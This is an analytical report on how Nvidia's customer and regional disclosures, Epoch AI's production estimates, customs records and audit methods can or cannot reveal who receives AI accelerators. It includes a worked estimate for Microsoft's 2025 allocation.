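Nvidia's figures by region have the same weakness. Until fiscal 2026 it sorted revenue by billing location, meaning where the direct customer received the invoice. On that basis, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue in fiscal 2025, or about $23.7 billion. Nvidia said at the time that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue.

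In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. Almost all the revenue previously attributed to Singapore moved to other countries. Together, countries outside the US, Taiwan and China now account for only $4.4 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue.

Neither method shows where the chips are used. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker has Nvidia invoice its Singapore office for chips that an American company will run in Malaysia. Nvidia would once have reported a sale to Singapore and would now report one to Taiwan. Neither Malaysia nor the United States would appear under either method.

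Nvidia partly corrects for this by estimating that end customers based in the US and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers. This is useful evidence that most of this revenue depends on demand from outside Taiwan, but it is a single estimate for a whole year, and a company based in the US may run its machines abroad.

Nvidia's revenue figure for China is also a poor guide to how many AI accelerators are in the country. Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of revenue in the quarter to July from direct customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. Licensed H200 sales were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, so they account for at most $0.9 billion of that total. The rest could include gaming chips and equipment that a Chinese company resells abroad. Lenovo, for example, is headquartered in Hong Kong and sells servers worldwide.

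The regional totals help narrow down who the anonymous customers are. In fiscal 2026 the largest bought about $47.5 billion of products, more than Nvidia's revenue from all its Taiwanese customers combined ($42.3 billion) and far more than Nvidia earned from China or the rest of the world. So this customer must have its headquarters in the US, but it could be a cloud company or a server maker such as Dell.

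### One customer revealed by subtraction

In August 2026 Nvidia unintentionally revealed a single customer's purchases over more than two years. It moved the unnamed company into the Hyperscale group, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised the figures for earlier quarters to match. The old figures remained available, and subtracting them from the revised ones gives Nvidia's revenue from that customer.

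Nvidia originally reported Hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026, then revised it to $43.1 billion. The customer had therefore bought about $5.2 billion of equipment that quarter, or 6% of Nvidia's total sales. The same subtraction gives purchases of $18.1 billion for fiscal 2026.

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Original Hyperscale revenue | Revised | Unnamed company's purchases |
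|---|---|---|---|
| First | $17.6 billion | $22.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $23.9 billion | $24.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Third | $30.3 billion | $35.1 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Fourth | $33.8 billion | $42.2 billion | $8.4 billion |

The company's purchases made up about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in the fourth quarter but only 8% over the full year, which is below the level at which Nvidia would have had to report them. Its purchases also varied widely from quarter to quarter, so a single quarter is not a reliable measure of any customer's allocation. A customer that gets $0.3 billion of equipment in a quarter may be a low priority for the supplier, or it may not have a building ready.

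Benzinga (2026) reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management linked the change to SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. He estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter and 3% in the quarter before. The 3% doesn't match the 6% from the subtraction, so either his estimate for that quarter was too low or Nvidia moved a different company. Nvidia hasn't named the company it moved, and the subtraction doesn't work for later quarters because there is no older version of the July figures.

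Because Nvidia revised nine quarters, an auditor can infer that Nvidia's records let it find one company's purchases going back to early 2024.

### Commitments, stock and deposits

Nvidia's supply commitments are the main public evidence of how much production it has reserved. Of the $279 billion it reported for late July, about $92 billion was due in the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029, with little after that.

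The filings show that the commitments rose by $160 billion in the quarter to July and, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), by a further $111 billion in the next. A claim that they rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, which Tom's Hardware attributed to the research firm SemiAnalysis, is too high. Much larger totals include other promises, such as the $540 billion in Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which covers commitments to customers as well as suppliers.

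Nvidia doesn't break down its supply commitments by supplier or component. AMD can see that Nvidia has promised to spend $88 billion in fiscal 2029, but not how much of that is for HBM or what share of SK Hynix's output Nvidia will buy. Nvidia also notes that it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders. The total is good evidence that Nvidia has reserved a great deal of supply, but it can't show that AMD lost any.

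Nvidia's inventory figures suggest that it isn't hoarding finished chips. Its finished goods fell from $8.8 billion in January to $6.9 billion in July, which would cover less than four weeks of sales at the July quarter's rate, while its raw materials tripled to $11.3 billion. Hoarding would produce the opposite pattern. But these figures exclude anything that server makers or cloud companies have already bought, so those buyers could still be holding large stocks.

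Nvidia's customers paid it $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier. The company doesn't report who paid or whether the money secured earlier delivery. Both facts would be important to an auditor testing Nvidia's claim that it runs a queue.

Nvidia also has $36 billion of agreements to rent computing from AI clouds that buy its equipment. Its obligation shrinks as the clouds find other customers for that computing. These agreements make the clouds' chip orders harder for an auditor to interpret as evidence of demand, since a cloud company may have ordered chips partly because Nvidia had promised to rent them.

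### Contracts with the numbers removed

Unlike a revenue total, a supply contract might show quantities, delivery dates and the buyer's rights if the supplier runs short. US-listed companies must file certain important contracts with the SEC, but they can usually keep ordinary sales and purchase agreements private unless their business substantially depends on them.

Companies can also redact parts of the contracts they do file. Before 2019, they had to apply to the SEC for confidential treatment and justify it. Since then, they have been able to redact terms without asking first, if the terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential. They must mark the redactions, and SEC staff can ask for the full text.

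Prices and volumes are the obvious terms to redact from a supply agreement. A reader may be left with a clause that requires the supplier to deliver an undisclosed number of units by an undisclosed date. The filing would still show that a reservation exists, and perhaps what happens if the supplier breaks it. Nvidia and TSMC may have no overall contract to redact, if Huang's description of their relationship is right.

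### What buyers' accounts add

If suppliers won't name their customers, the customers' own accounts might identify them. The big cloud companies publish their capital spending, but that total includes buildings, power equipment and chips of their own design. Microsoft has also told investors roughly what share goes to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, but that share doesn't show how much went to Nvidia and how much to AMD or Intel.

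Smaller specialists disclose more because they have less other business to report. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus stated that it had more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2024 and that 62% of its revenue that year came from Microsoft. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed a $6.3 billion agreement that requires Nvidia to buy its unsold cloud capacity through April 2032. CoreWeave's filings thus provided a customer's name, a quantity and a link to the supplier, which is more than anyone could learn from Nvidia's percentages.

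Combining the accounts of different companies is harder. Chips can leave Nvidia in one reporting period and reach the buyer in the next, and the companies' financial years also end in different months, Nvidia's in January, Microsoft's in June and Amazon's in December. A server maker's accounts may not help, since it can also leave its customers anonymous. Many AI developers are private companies, which publish no comparable accounts.

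Buyers' filings can confirm that a company owns a lot of accelerators, and occasionally show how many. They rarely show when the company ordered the chips, so an auditor can't use them to check its place in a queue. Epoch AI combines such disclosures with company statements and analysts' research to estimate who owns the world's AI chips.

### The argument over confidentiality

Suppliers have good reasons to keep customers' orders private. A cloud company that could see a rival's orders for next year would know roughly how much capacity the rival planned to add, and if AMD could see Nvidia's orders, it would know which customers to approach. Contracts often forbid suppliers from revealing such details. Delivery schedules could also help a thief or saboteur find valuable hardware, although a quarterly total would help them much less than an address.

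Publication could even damage competition. If each of the three HBM makers could see what the others sold to every customer, they would find it easier to divide the market and notice when one of them broke the agreement. Two of the three, Samsung and SK Hynix (then called Hynix), pleaded guilty in the US in 2005 to fixing the price of ordinary memory chips.

Investors who want more disclosure worry most about dependence on a few buyers. Dave Novosel, an analyst at Gimme Credit, told Fortune in 2025 that Nvidia's concentrated revenue was "a significant risk", though its customers' large cash reserves reassured him. The investment newsletter capefearadvisors, in *NVIDIA Q1 FY27*, objects to how Nvidia now groups its customers. The group outside Hyperscale combines small cloud providers in which Nvidia owns shares, national AI projects and ordinary companies, so investors can't tell how much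 of its growth comes from customers that Nvidia helps to finance. Huang defended the grouping as the simplest way to understand the business.

That complaint has some force because Nvidia has been in trouble before over what it told investors about its buyers. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to disclose how much cryptocurrency miners contributed to its gaming chip sales in fiscal 2018. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. Investors are also suing over its statements about miners' demand and its resellers' inventory. Nvidia says a federal court in California allowed them to proceed as a class in March 2026, and it doesn't consider a loss probable.

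In both cases, investors wanted to know what kind of buyer was behind the growth and whether the demand would last, and neither case depended on customers' names. A supplier could give investors this information without disclosing its orders. It could estimate the share of revenue from each final buyer above 10%, whether the chips were sold directly or through intermediaries, and leave out the names. Nvidia did this for its largest indirect customer in fiscal 2024. Competitors would probably guess some of the identities, as they already do with TSMC's Customer A, but they would learn nothing about prices, delivery dates or next year's orders.

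## Estimating customers' shares from production and trade data

As long as suppliers keep their customers' shares private, outsiders have to estimate them. Some estimate how many chips a factory could have made and divide that total among the likely buyers. Others search customs records. Either method can produce a usable number, but the error grows with every step between the factory and the customer.

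### From TSMC's revenue to wafers

Epoch AI has published a version of the factory method for 2024 and 2025, with its assumptions listed. It estimates how many advanced wafers and how much packaging and HBM the industry produced each quarter. It separately estimates how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon needed for the chips they made. Dividing a designer's need for an input by the industry's output of it gives that designer's share.

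Epoch AI estimates wafer production from the revenue TSMC publishes for each generation of manufacturing process. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 a wafer, Epoch AI's middle estimate, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000. To estimate the world total, it assumes that TSMC has 85% to 95% of the relevant capacity.

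Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis' own estimates in each quarter of 2025. The last column below divides TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis' count to find the price per wafer that would reconcile the two estimates.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis' wafers | Gap | Price that would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
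| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suspects the gap comes from its use of a fixed price, since TSMC charges customers different amounts and the mix of orders changes. That could well be right, but in two of the four quarters the price would have to be above the top of Epoch AI's own range. Over the whole year the gap is 8%, which is small compared with some of the errors in later steps of the estimate.

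### From wafers to accelerators

TSMC cuts each wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and some of them don't work. For chips made on advanced processes, typically 50% to 85% pass testing, and large dies fail more often. Suppose 60 large dies fit on a wafer. Between 30 and 51 will work, and since Nvidia's Blackwell GPU uses two, the wafer yields enough for 15 to 25 GPUs. Packaging then destroys a few more, because a failed package takes its dies and memory with it. Epoch AI's formula is:

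wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Even a perfect wafer count would be a poor guide to AI chip production, because the four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. Packaging and HBM are much better guides. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for about 87% of CoWoS capacity and 90% of the HBM market. In another Epoch AI analysis, the packaging share is over 90% and the wafer share about 12%, so these estimates can easily vary by a few percentage points.

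TSMC has published a growth rate for its packaging capacity, which TrendForce reports as more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, but converting that rate into wafers requires a starting figure. Epoch AI instead interpolates linearly between industry reports of year-end capacity.

To find out how much of that capacity each designer used, Epoch AI needs to know how many chips the designer made. For Nvidia, it divides revenue from each generation of chips by an estimated price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Jensen Huang gave a rare chance to check the result in late 2025, when he said that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October, and 4 million of the previous generation, Hopper. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low, and 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high. Both errors may have arisen because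 the model credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. This is decent accuracy for an outsider, but it applies only to Nvidia's totals, not to estimates of each customer's share.

Sales figures also leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not sold. Nvidia reports the value of its inventory in dollars, so Epoch AI divides by an estimated production cost, about $3,480 for an H200, to estimate the number of chips. For unfinished chips, it guesses that 70% have reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%.

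When the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia designed for China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Using its cost estimate, Epoch AI converted this to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. The write-off also shows a problem with the factory method, since those chips used packaging and memory without reaching a customer.

### Using memory to find missing buyers

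Epoch AI also uses HBM to measure output. HBM makers don't consistently report their HBM sales, so Epoch AI calculates the size of the whole market by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. It then adjusts the quarterly results to fit Micron's annual totals for the market, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

HBM that the four designers didn't use is counted as "Other". This category made up 36% of the market, or $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024 and fell to 15% a few months later. The timing fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China that month. If each stack held 16 gigabytes at $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The upper figure is more than half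 of the $2.65 billion.

So production data can reveal a group of buyers that nobody set out to measure, but not who they are. "Other" also includes unused capacity, stock held by suppliers and Epoch AI's mistakes. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, which depend on guesses about when each component went into a chip.

### Dividing Nvidia's chips among their owners

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI begins with Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. For individual companies, it relies on analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent. The research firm Omdia instead estimated the number of chips bought, putting Microsoft's 2024 purchases at 485,000 Hoppers, more than twice as many as Meta's.

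Epoch AI then adjusts these estimates until they fit Nvidia's totals and the companies' capital spending. Analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for Meta to about 13%. Its final estimates for 2025 also include about 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

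Nvidia's total limits the error in the sum of these estimates, but not in each company's share. If Epoch AI overestimated Google's share by two percentage points and underestimated Oracle's by two, the sum would still match. It is also somewhat uncertain which companies belong in the group, because Nvidia sometimes refers to "large cloud service providers" and sometimes to "hyperscalers". Epoch AI infers that Nvidia counts Meta only among the hyperscalers.

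Estimates are more precise when a buyer discloses more. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts. Allowing for newer chips that use more electricity, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave installed between 237,000 and 258,000 GPUs that year. At typical rental prices, its whole fleet would have earned $4.93 billion, close to CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of GPUs as Nvidia's other customers outside China, so the range may be too narrow, but it is still far better than any estimate that can be made for Microsoft.

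Epoch AI converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. By this measure, it estimates that the five largest US owners held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about 25%, mostly its own TPUs, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*), so ownership estimates don't show which customers cloud companies allow to rent it.

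Nine days after launching the ownership data, Epoch AI corrected a mistake. It had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was nearly as large as its estimate for all of China. Epoch AI publishes its corrections, but a bank might never discover the same mistake in a private spreadsheet.

### A worked example: Microsoft in 2025

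The calculation below estimates how many Nvidia accelerators Microsoft got in 2025. It starts from packaging wafers and uses a low and a high value for every input. For simplicity, it treats every Nvidia wafer as if it carried Blackwell GPUs.

| Step | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers for all customers | 600,000 | 690,000 | Straight line between the year-end reports Epoch AI uses |
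| Nvidia's share | 55% | 62% | Assumed, around Epoch AI's 58.5% |
| Accelerators per wafer | 14 | 17 | Size of the package |
| Packages that work | 90% | 97% | Assumed, a little below the yields of TSMC's older packaging |
| **Nvidia accelerators** | **4.2 million** | **7.1 million** | |
| Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 18% | 21% | Epoch AI's estimates from capital spending and from analysts |
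| Adjustment for Microsoft's discount | × 1.03 | × 1.06 | Epoch AI |
| **Microsoft's accelerators** | **770,000** | **1.57 million** | |

The number of packages per wafer depends on their size. Each Blackwell die is close to the largest that a chipmaking machine can print at once, about 26 by 33 millimetres. Two of these dies and eight HBM stacks, each 11 millimetres square, need a rectangle of roughly 50 by 55 millimetres, and 16 such rectangles fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer. Making the package a few millimetres smaller allows a 17th to fit, while making it slightly larger wastes more space at the wafer's edge.

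A company that pays less per chip than average gets a larger share of the chips than its share of revenue. If large cloud companies buy a fraction *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average customer. Epoch AI assumes *h* is about half and *d* is 5% to 10%.

Each input's low and high values differ by at most 21%, but multiplying the inputs together gives a high estimate about twice the low one. Those estimates require every input to be at the same extreme, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a reasonable range is about 940,000 to 1.29 million. Epoch AI accounts for this by running its model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs.

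Memory purchases provide a rough check on the number of Nvidia accelerators. TrendForce, quoted by Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia bought 68% of HBM by value in 2025, or about $23.8 billion worth. At $15 a gigabyte, that would equip 5.5 million B300 GPUs or 8.3 million B200s, which use less memory, so the low estimate of 4.2 million Nvidia accelerators would be too low. At $20 a gigabyte, which is also within the usual range, it would equip a quarter fewer, and 4.2 million would be possible.

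Two simplifications bias the estimate in opposite directions. Nvidia also packaged Hopper chips in 2025, and more of those fit on a wafer, so it may have made more accelerators than the table shows. But it didn't sell everything it made. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year.

A more basic problem is that the calculation is partly circular. Epoch AI calculated Nvidia's 58.5% share of packaging from estimates of how many chips Nvidia made, and the table converts that share back into chips. A fully independent estimate would need a packaging share obtained from TSMC or its suppliers.

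The method is too imprecise to help the mid-sized cloud company waiting for 10,000 accelerators. Its order is about 0.2% of Nvidia's output, and even the narrower range for Microsoft is 35 times the size of that order.

### Analysts' shares and their unnamed sources

Investment banks and the trade press publish estimates of customers' shares of packaging capacity, which may come from people in the supply chain. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, about 60% of the 1 million total, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). DigiTimes reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. An unofficial copy of a Morgan Stanley table lists 875,000 of 1,479,000 wafers for Nvidia.

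Nvidia's share is about 60% in both sets of Morgan Stanley figures, but the table shows 47% more wafers. Part of the increase is probably real, because TSMC has been raising its plans. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's target as 125,000 wafers a month, above the 90,000 to 110,000 that Epoch AI uses for the end of 2026. A stable percentage can make a forecast look more reliable than it is, and an estimate of Nvidia's chips based on July's figure would have been far off.

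Morgan Stanley attributes its table to "our Asian supply chain checks". This presumably means conversations with suppliers, but readers can't tell which suppliers, what they had seen or whether they also talk to DigiTimes.

Epoch AI compares its estimates with analysts' and finds them close. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The figures for AMD in 2025 are 55,000 and 52,000. The estimates for Google's TPUs are further apart, at 81,000 and 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan includes other chips that Broadcom makes. Epoch AI takes the agreement as a reason for confidence, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimates may not be independent. For example, Epoch AI takes some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki and also uses SemiWiki's estimates of customers' shares to check its results. If Epoch AI and the analysts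 all rely on the same few people at suppliers, their estimates could share the same errors.

### What customs statistics can add

Customs statistics can partly show where chips go, which production estimates can't. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) tracks dozens of trade and industry series, including imports of blank wafers, exports of memory and the output of Taiwanese server makers. An earlier edition, *Chipbook Sample* (2025), used Korean memory data to infer that HBM consumption was still growing.

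The main difficulty is that customs codes are too broad. Code 8542 covers processors, memory chips and amplifiers, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. Code 8471 covers computers, including both laptops and AI servers. In *NY N359764* (2026), US Customs and Border Protection placed an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs under that heading. Longer codes separate some of these products, but Taiwan's public trade data offered only the four-digit heading, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

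That article reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. For the same month and product group, TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports almost $2 billion of GPUs. All three sources report that shipments rose sharply, but each would lead to a different estimate of the number of GPUs.

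Estimating chip numbers from dollar values is also risky when prices are changing. TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that South Korea's chip exports in April 2026 weighed 11.9% less than a year earlier, while their value rose sharply. An analyst who assumed last year's prices would conclude that Korea had shipped far more memory. The drop in weight might mean that it shipped less, but it could also reflect a shift towards HBM, which is light for its value.

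Transshipment, where goods pass through one country on the way to another, also makes trade data harder to interpret. In August 2026 DIGITIMES relayed SemiAnalysis' finding that Korean HBM exports had shifted sharply from Taiwan to Malaysia. Malaysian AI companies have no use for loose memory stacks, so the most likely explanation is that packaging work has moved there. The finished accelerators could then be shipped anywhere. Transshipment can also lead to double counting. When Taiwan ships GPUs to a Malaysian server factory that sends the finished servers to Texas, both countries record an export, and adding the two together counts the same GPUs twice.

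Governments can write narrower customs codes. For its 2026 chip tariff, the US defined a heading by memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. One range in CBP's notice is narrow enough to single out chips like Nvidia's H200. Another heading covers chips for large US data centres. Monthly totals under such headings would let outsiders count US chip imports much more accurately, but would not identify the buyers.

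### Names on shipping records

A ship's manifest lists its cargo and can name the sender and the recipient. US customs releases some of this information under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*. Companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius, which International Trade Today lists among the regular users of the data, build searchable databases from it. The public data on imports include the port, the weight, a description of the goods and both names, but the recipient's name is confidential for exports.

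An importer can have its own name and its suppliers' names withheld for two years at a time by filing a certification, without explaining how publication would hurt it. Journalists may copy the withheld names from the manifest, but they can't publish them while the certification lasts.

These rules matter less for AI accelerators, which are light and expensive and usually travel by air. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012) exempts air cargo data from disclosure. A more recent text on CustomsMobile adds that the owner of the information can agree in writing to release it, but a cloud company has little reason to do so. A search of US manifests for Microsoft's GPUs will therefore probably find nothing, even if Microsoft has never asked for confidentiality.

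Researchers have had more success in Asia. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware with about 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, according to Thairath Online. These records identify the customer and the number of chips, but they don't track the chips after import. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that Nvidia later counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The customs data can't explain the difference. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

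Shipment records are better for proving that smuggling happened than for measuring how often it happens. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough for about 540 H100s at $25,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and says the true total is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from indictments and investigative journalism, that a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025.

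### Which claims outsiders can test

Outsiders can roughly check a claim about how many chips a customer received if the customer is large. If Nvidia said that it had delivered 3 million Blackwells to Microsoft in 2025, the worked example would refute the claim, because that is almost twice the highest estimate. But the example couldn't show whether Microsoft got 1.1 million or 1.2 million. For smaller buyers, outsiders need a disclosure like CoreWeave's or customs records like Megaspeed's. Public records are often worst for American companies, whose chips arrive by air and whose purchases may fall below the 10% of revenue at which Nvidia has to report a customer. These data also lack order dates, so outsiders still can't check Nvidia's queue.

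A fall in one customer's share of packaging doesn't show that another customer displaced it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share rose from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and its wafer counts imply that AMD's fell from about 14% to under 9%. But total capacity grew so fast that AMD's wafers still increased, from 49,000 to 55,000. AMD may have wanted 80,000 and lost the rest to Nvidia, or it may have got everything it asked for.

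Some evidence suggests that rivals gave up capacity voluntarily. According to Wccftech's *TSMC's Customers Like AMD and Broadcom Are Releasing CoWoS-S Capacity*, Morgan Stanley found that AMD and Broadcom had released packaging capacity because of weak demand, and that Nvidia could then convert it for its own chips. If so, Nvidia gained share without taking capacity that AMD still wanted. Nvidia's share of HBM rose even more, from 46% to 69%. Epoch AI attributes this partly to larger memories in Nvidia's newer chips and partly to US export controls that cut off Chinese buyers.

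Wafer counts and customs records cover only what companies made and shipped, so they don't include AMD's rejected requests or TSMC's alternative plans, which would settle the matter. For the same reason, they can't resolve the dispute over whether H200 exports reduced American buyers' supply.

A supplier's reasons for favoring a customer are even harder to infer from production and trade data. TSMC might give Nvidia a packaging slot because Nvidia pays more, commits earlier or has been a good customer for 30 years, and Epoch AI would count the same number of wafers in each case.

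## What an auditor with full access could establish

Suppose an independent auditor could open all of a chip designer's systems, count its stock and question any employee. The systems would show who ordered what, when the chips came back from packaging and where they went, so the auditor wouldn't have to estimate wafers from revenue or search customs data for names. The auditor would still need permission to enter TSMC or a customer's data centre, but would have far more access than any outsider.

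Cedar, the cloud company that ordered 10,000 accelerators in January and had received 2,000 by the end of June, is a good test case for an auditor. Alder is the larger company that received 8,000 in June. Cedar wants to know how many chips each company got, whether the designer kept to its queue, whether Alder's order delayed Cedar's, and why Cedar is waiting.

### From a claim to a set of records

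The auditor first needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "Cedar received 2,000 accelerators between 1 April and 30 June." Everyone must agree on whether "received" refers to the day a chip leaves the designer or the day it reaches Cedar. The auditor has to use the same definition for every customer. Otherwise, the designer can choose whichever date makes a delivery look on time.

The claim covers one quarter, but the auditor needs records going back to when the designer reserved the wafers and memory for June's chips. These include every dated order with its later changes, production reports, shipping records with serial numbers, and stock lists. Another company holds a matching copy of most of these. TSMC has its own invoices, carriers have delivery papers, and customers know what they unpacked, so comparing the two versions could expose a falsified shipment.

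### Balancing the chips

The auditor then checks that the totals add up. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and plutonium, using an equation that the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* sets out:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose the designer starts April with 40,000 finished accelerators and receives 1.2 million more from packaging during the quarter. It ships 1.17 million and scraps 10,000, so it should have 60,000 left. If the auditor counts 59,000, then 1,000 are missing.

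When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a site's nuclear material with its records, it expects no discrepancy in countable items and investigates any it finds, though the cause may be only a bookkeeping mistake. It expects some discrepancy in powders and liquids because nobody can measure them exactly. Its standard for the typical error is 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% for separately stored waste.

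Finished accelerators can be counted, so the records should account for every one. Earlier stages are harder to check because so many dies fail. Suppose TSMC makes 20,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, and 62% of the dies work, but the designer reports 60%. That leaves 24,000 good dies unreported, enough for 12,000 two-die GPUs, which is more than Cedar's whole order. The IAEA warns of the same trick with nuclear material, where an operator can adjust unverified discards until the records balance.

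An auditor can guard against this by comparing the reported scrap with the test results for each wafer. The auditor can also check the memory. Twelve thousand Blackwell GPUs need 96,000 stacks of HBM, so a designer that hid the GPUs would also have to explain where those stacks went.

The books can also balance when chips are missing. If someone takes 1,000 accelerators from the warehouse without changing the books, they will still show 60,000, and only a physical count will reveal the loss. Even a correct count doesn't show who got the chips. If the designer had sent 1,000 of Cedar's accelerators to Alder, the total shipped would be the same.

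### Asking the customers

To find out who received the chips, the auditor asks the customers. Financial auditors routinely do this to check that a company's sales are real. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone. Under the standard, the auditor must choose which items to confirm and exchange letters directly with the customer. If the customer replies to the supplier instead, the auditor asks the customer to resend the reply directly to the auditor.

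The wording of the request affects the strength of the evidence. An auditor can ask Alder to confirm that it received 8,000 accelerators, or leave the number blank for Alder to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence because Alder has to look the number up, but fewer customers reply. Asking customers to respond only if they disagree gives much weaker evidence, since silence may mean that nobody opened the letter. If no reliable answer comes, the auditor can check payments, signed contracts and carriers' shipping documents instead.

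For chips sold through a server maker, the auditor would need confirmation from both the server maker and its customer. Dell, for example, can confirm that 8,000 accelerators reached its factory, but only the cloud company can confirm that it received the finished machines. The auditor would have to trace serial numbers from one company to the other, and neither has to cooperate with an auditor hired by the chip designer.

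The customer may also have reasons to give a misleading answer, and the PCAOB requires auditors to consider them. A small cloud company that hopes for more chips next quarter will be reluctant to contradict its supplier, while one that is preparing to sue it may contradict it too readily.

The PCAOB also suggests that auditors ask about unusual terms in risky deals, including oral side agreements and "bill and hold" sales, in which the supplier invoices goods but keeps them in its own warehouse. An auditor who looked only at orders and invoices could miss that Alder had a spoken promise of priority, or that it had paid for chips it hadn't received.

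### How many records to check

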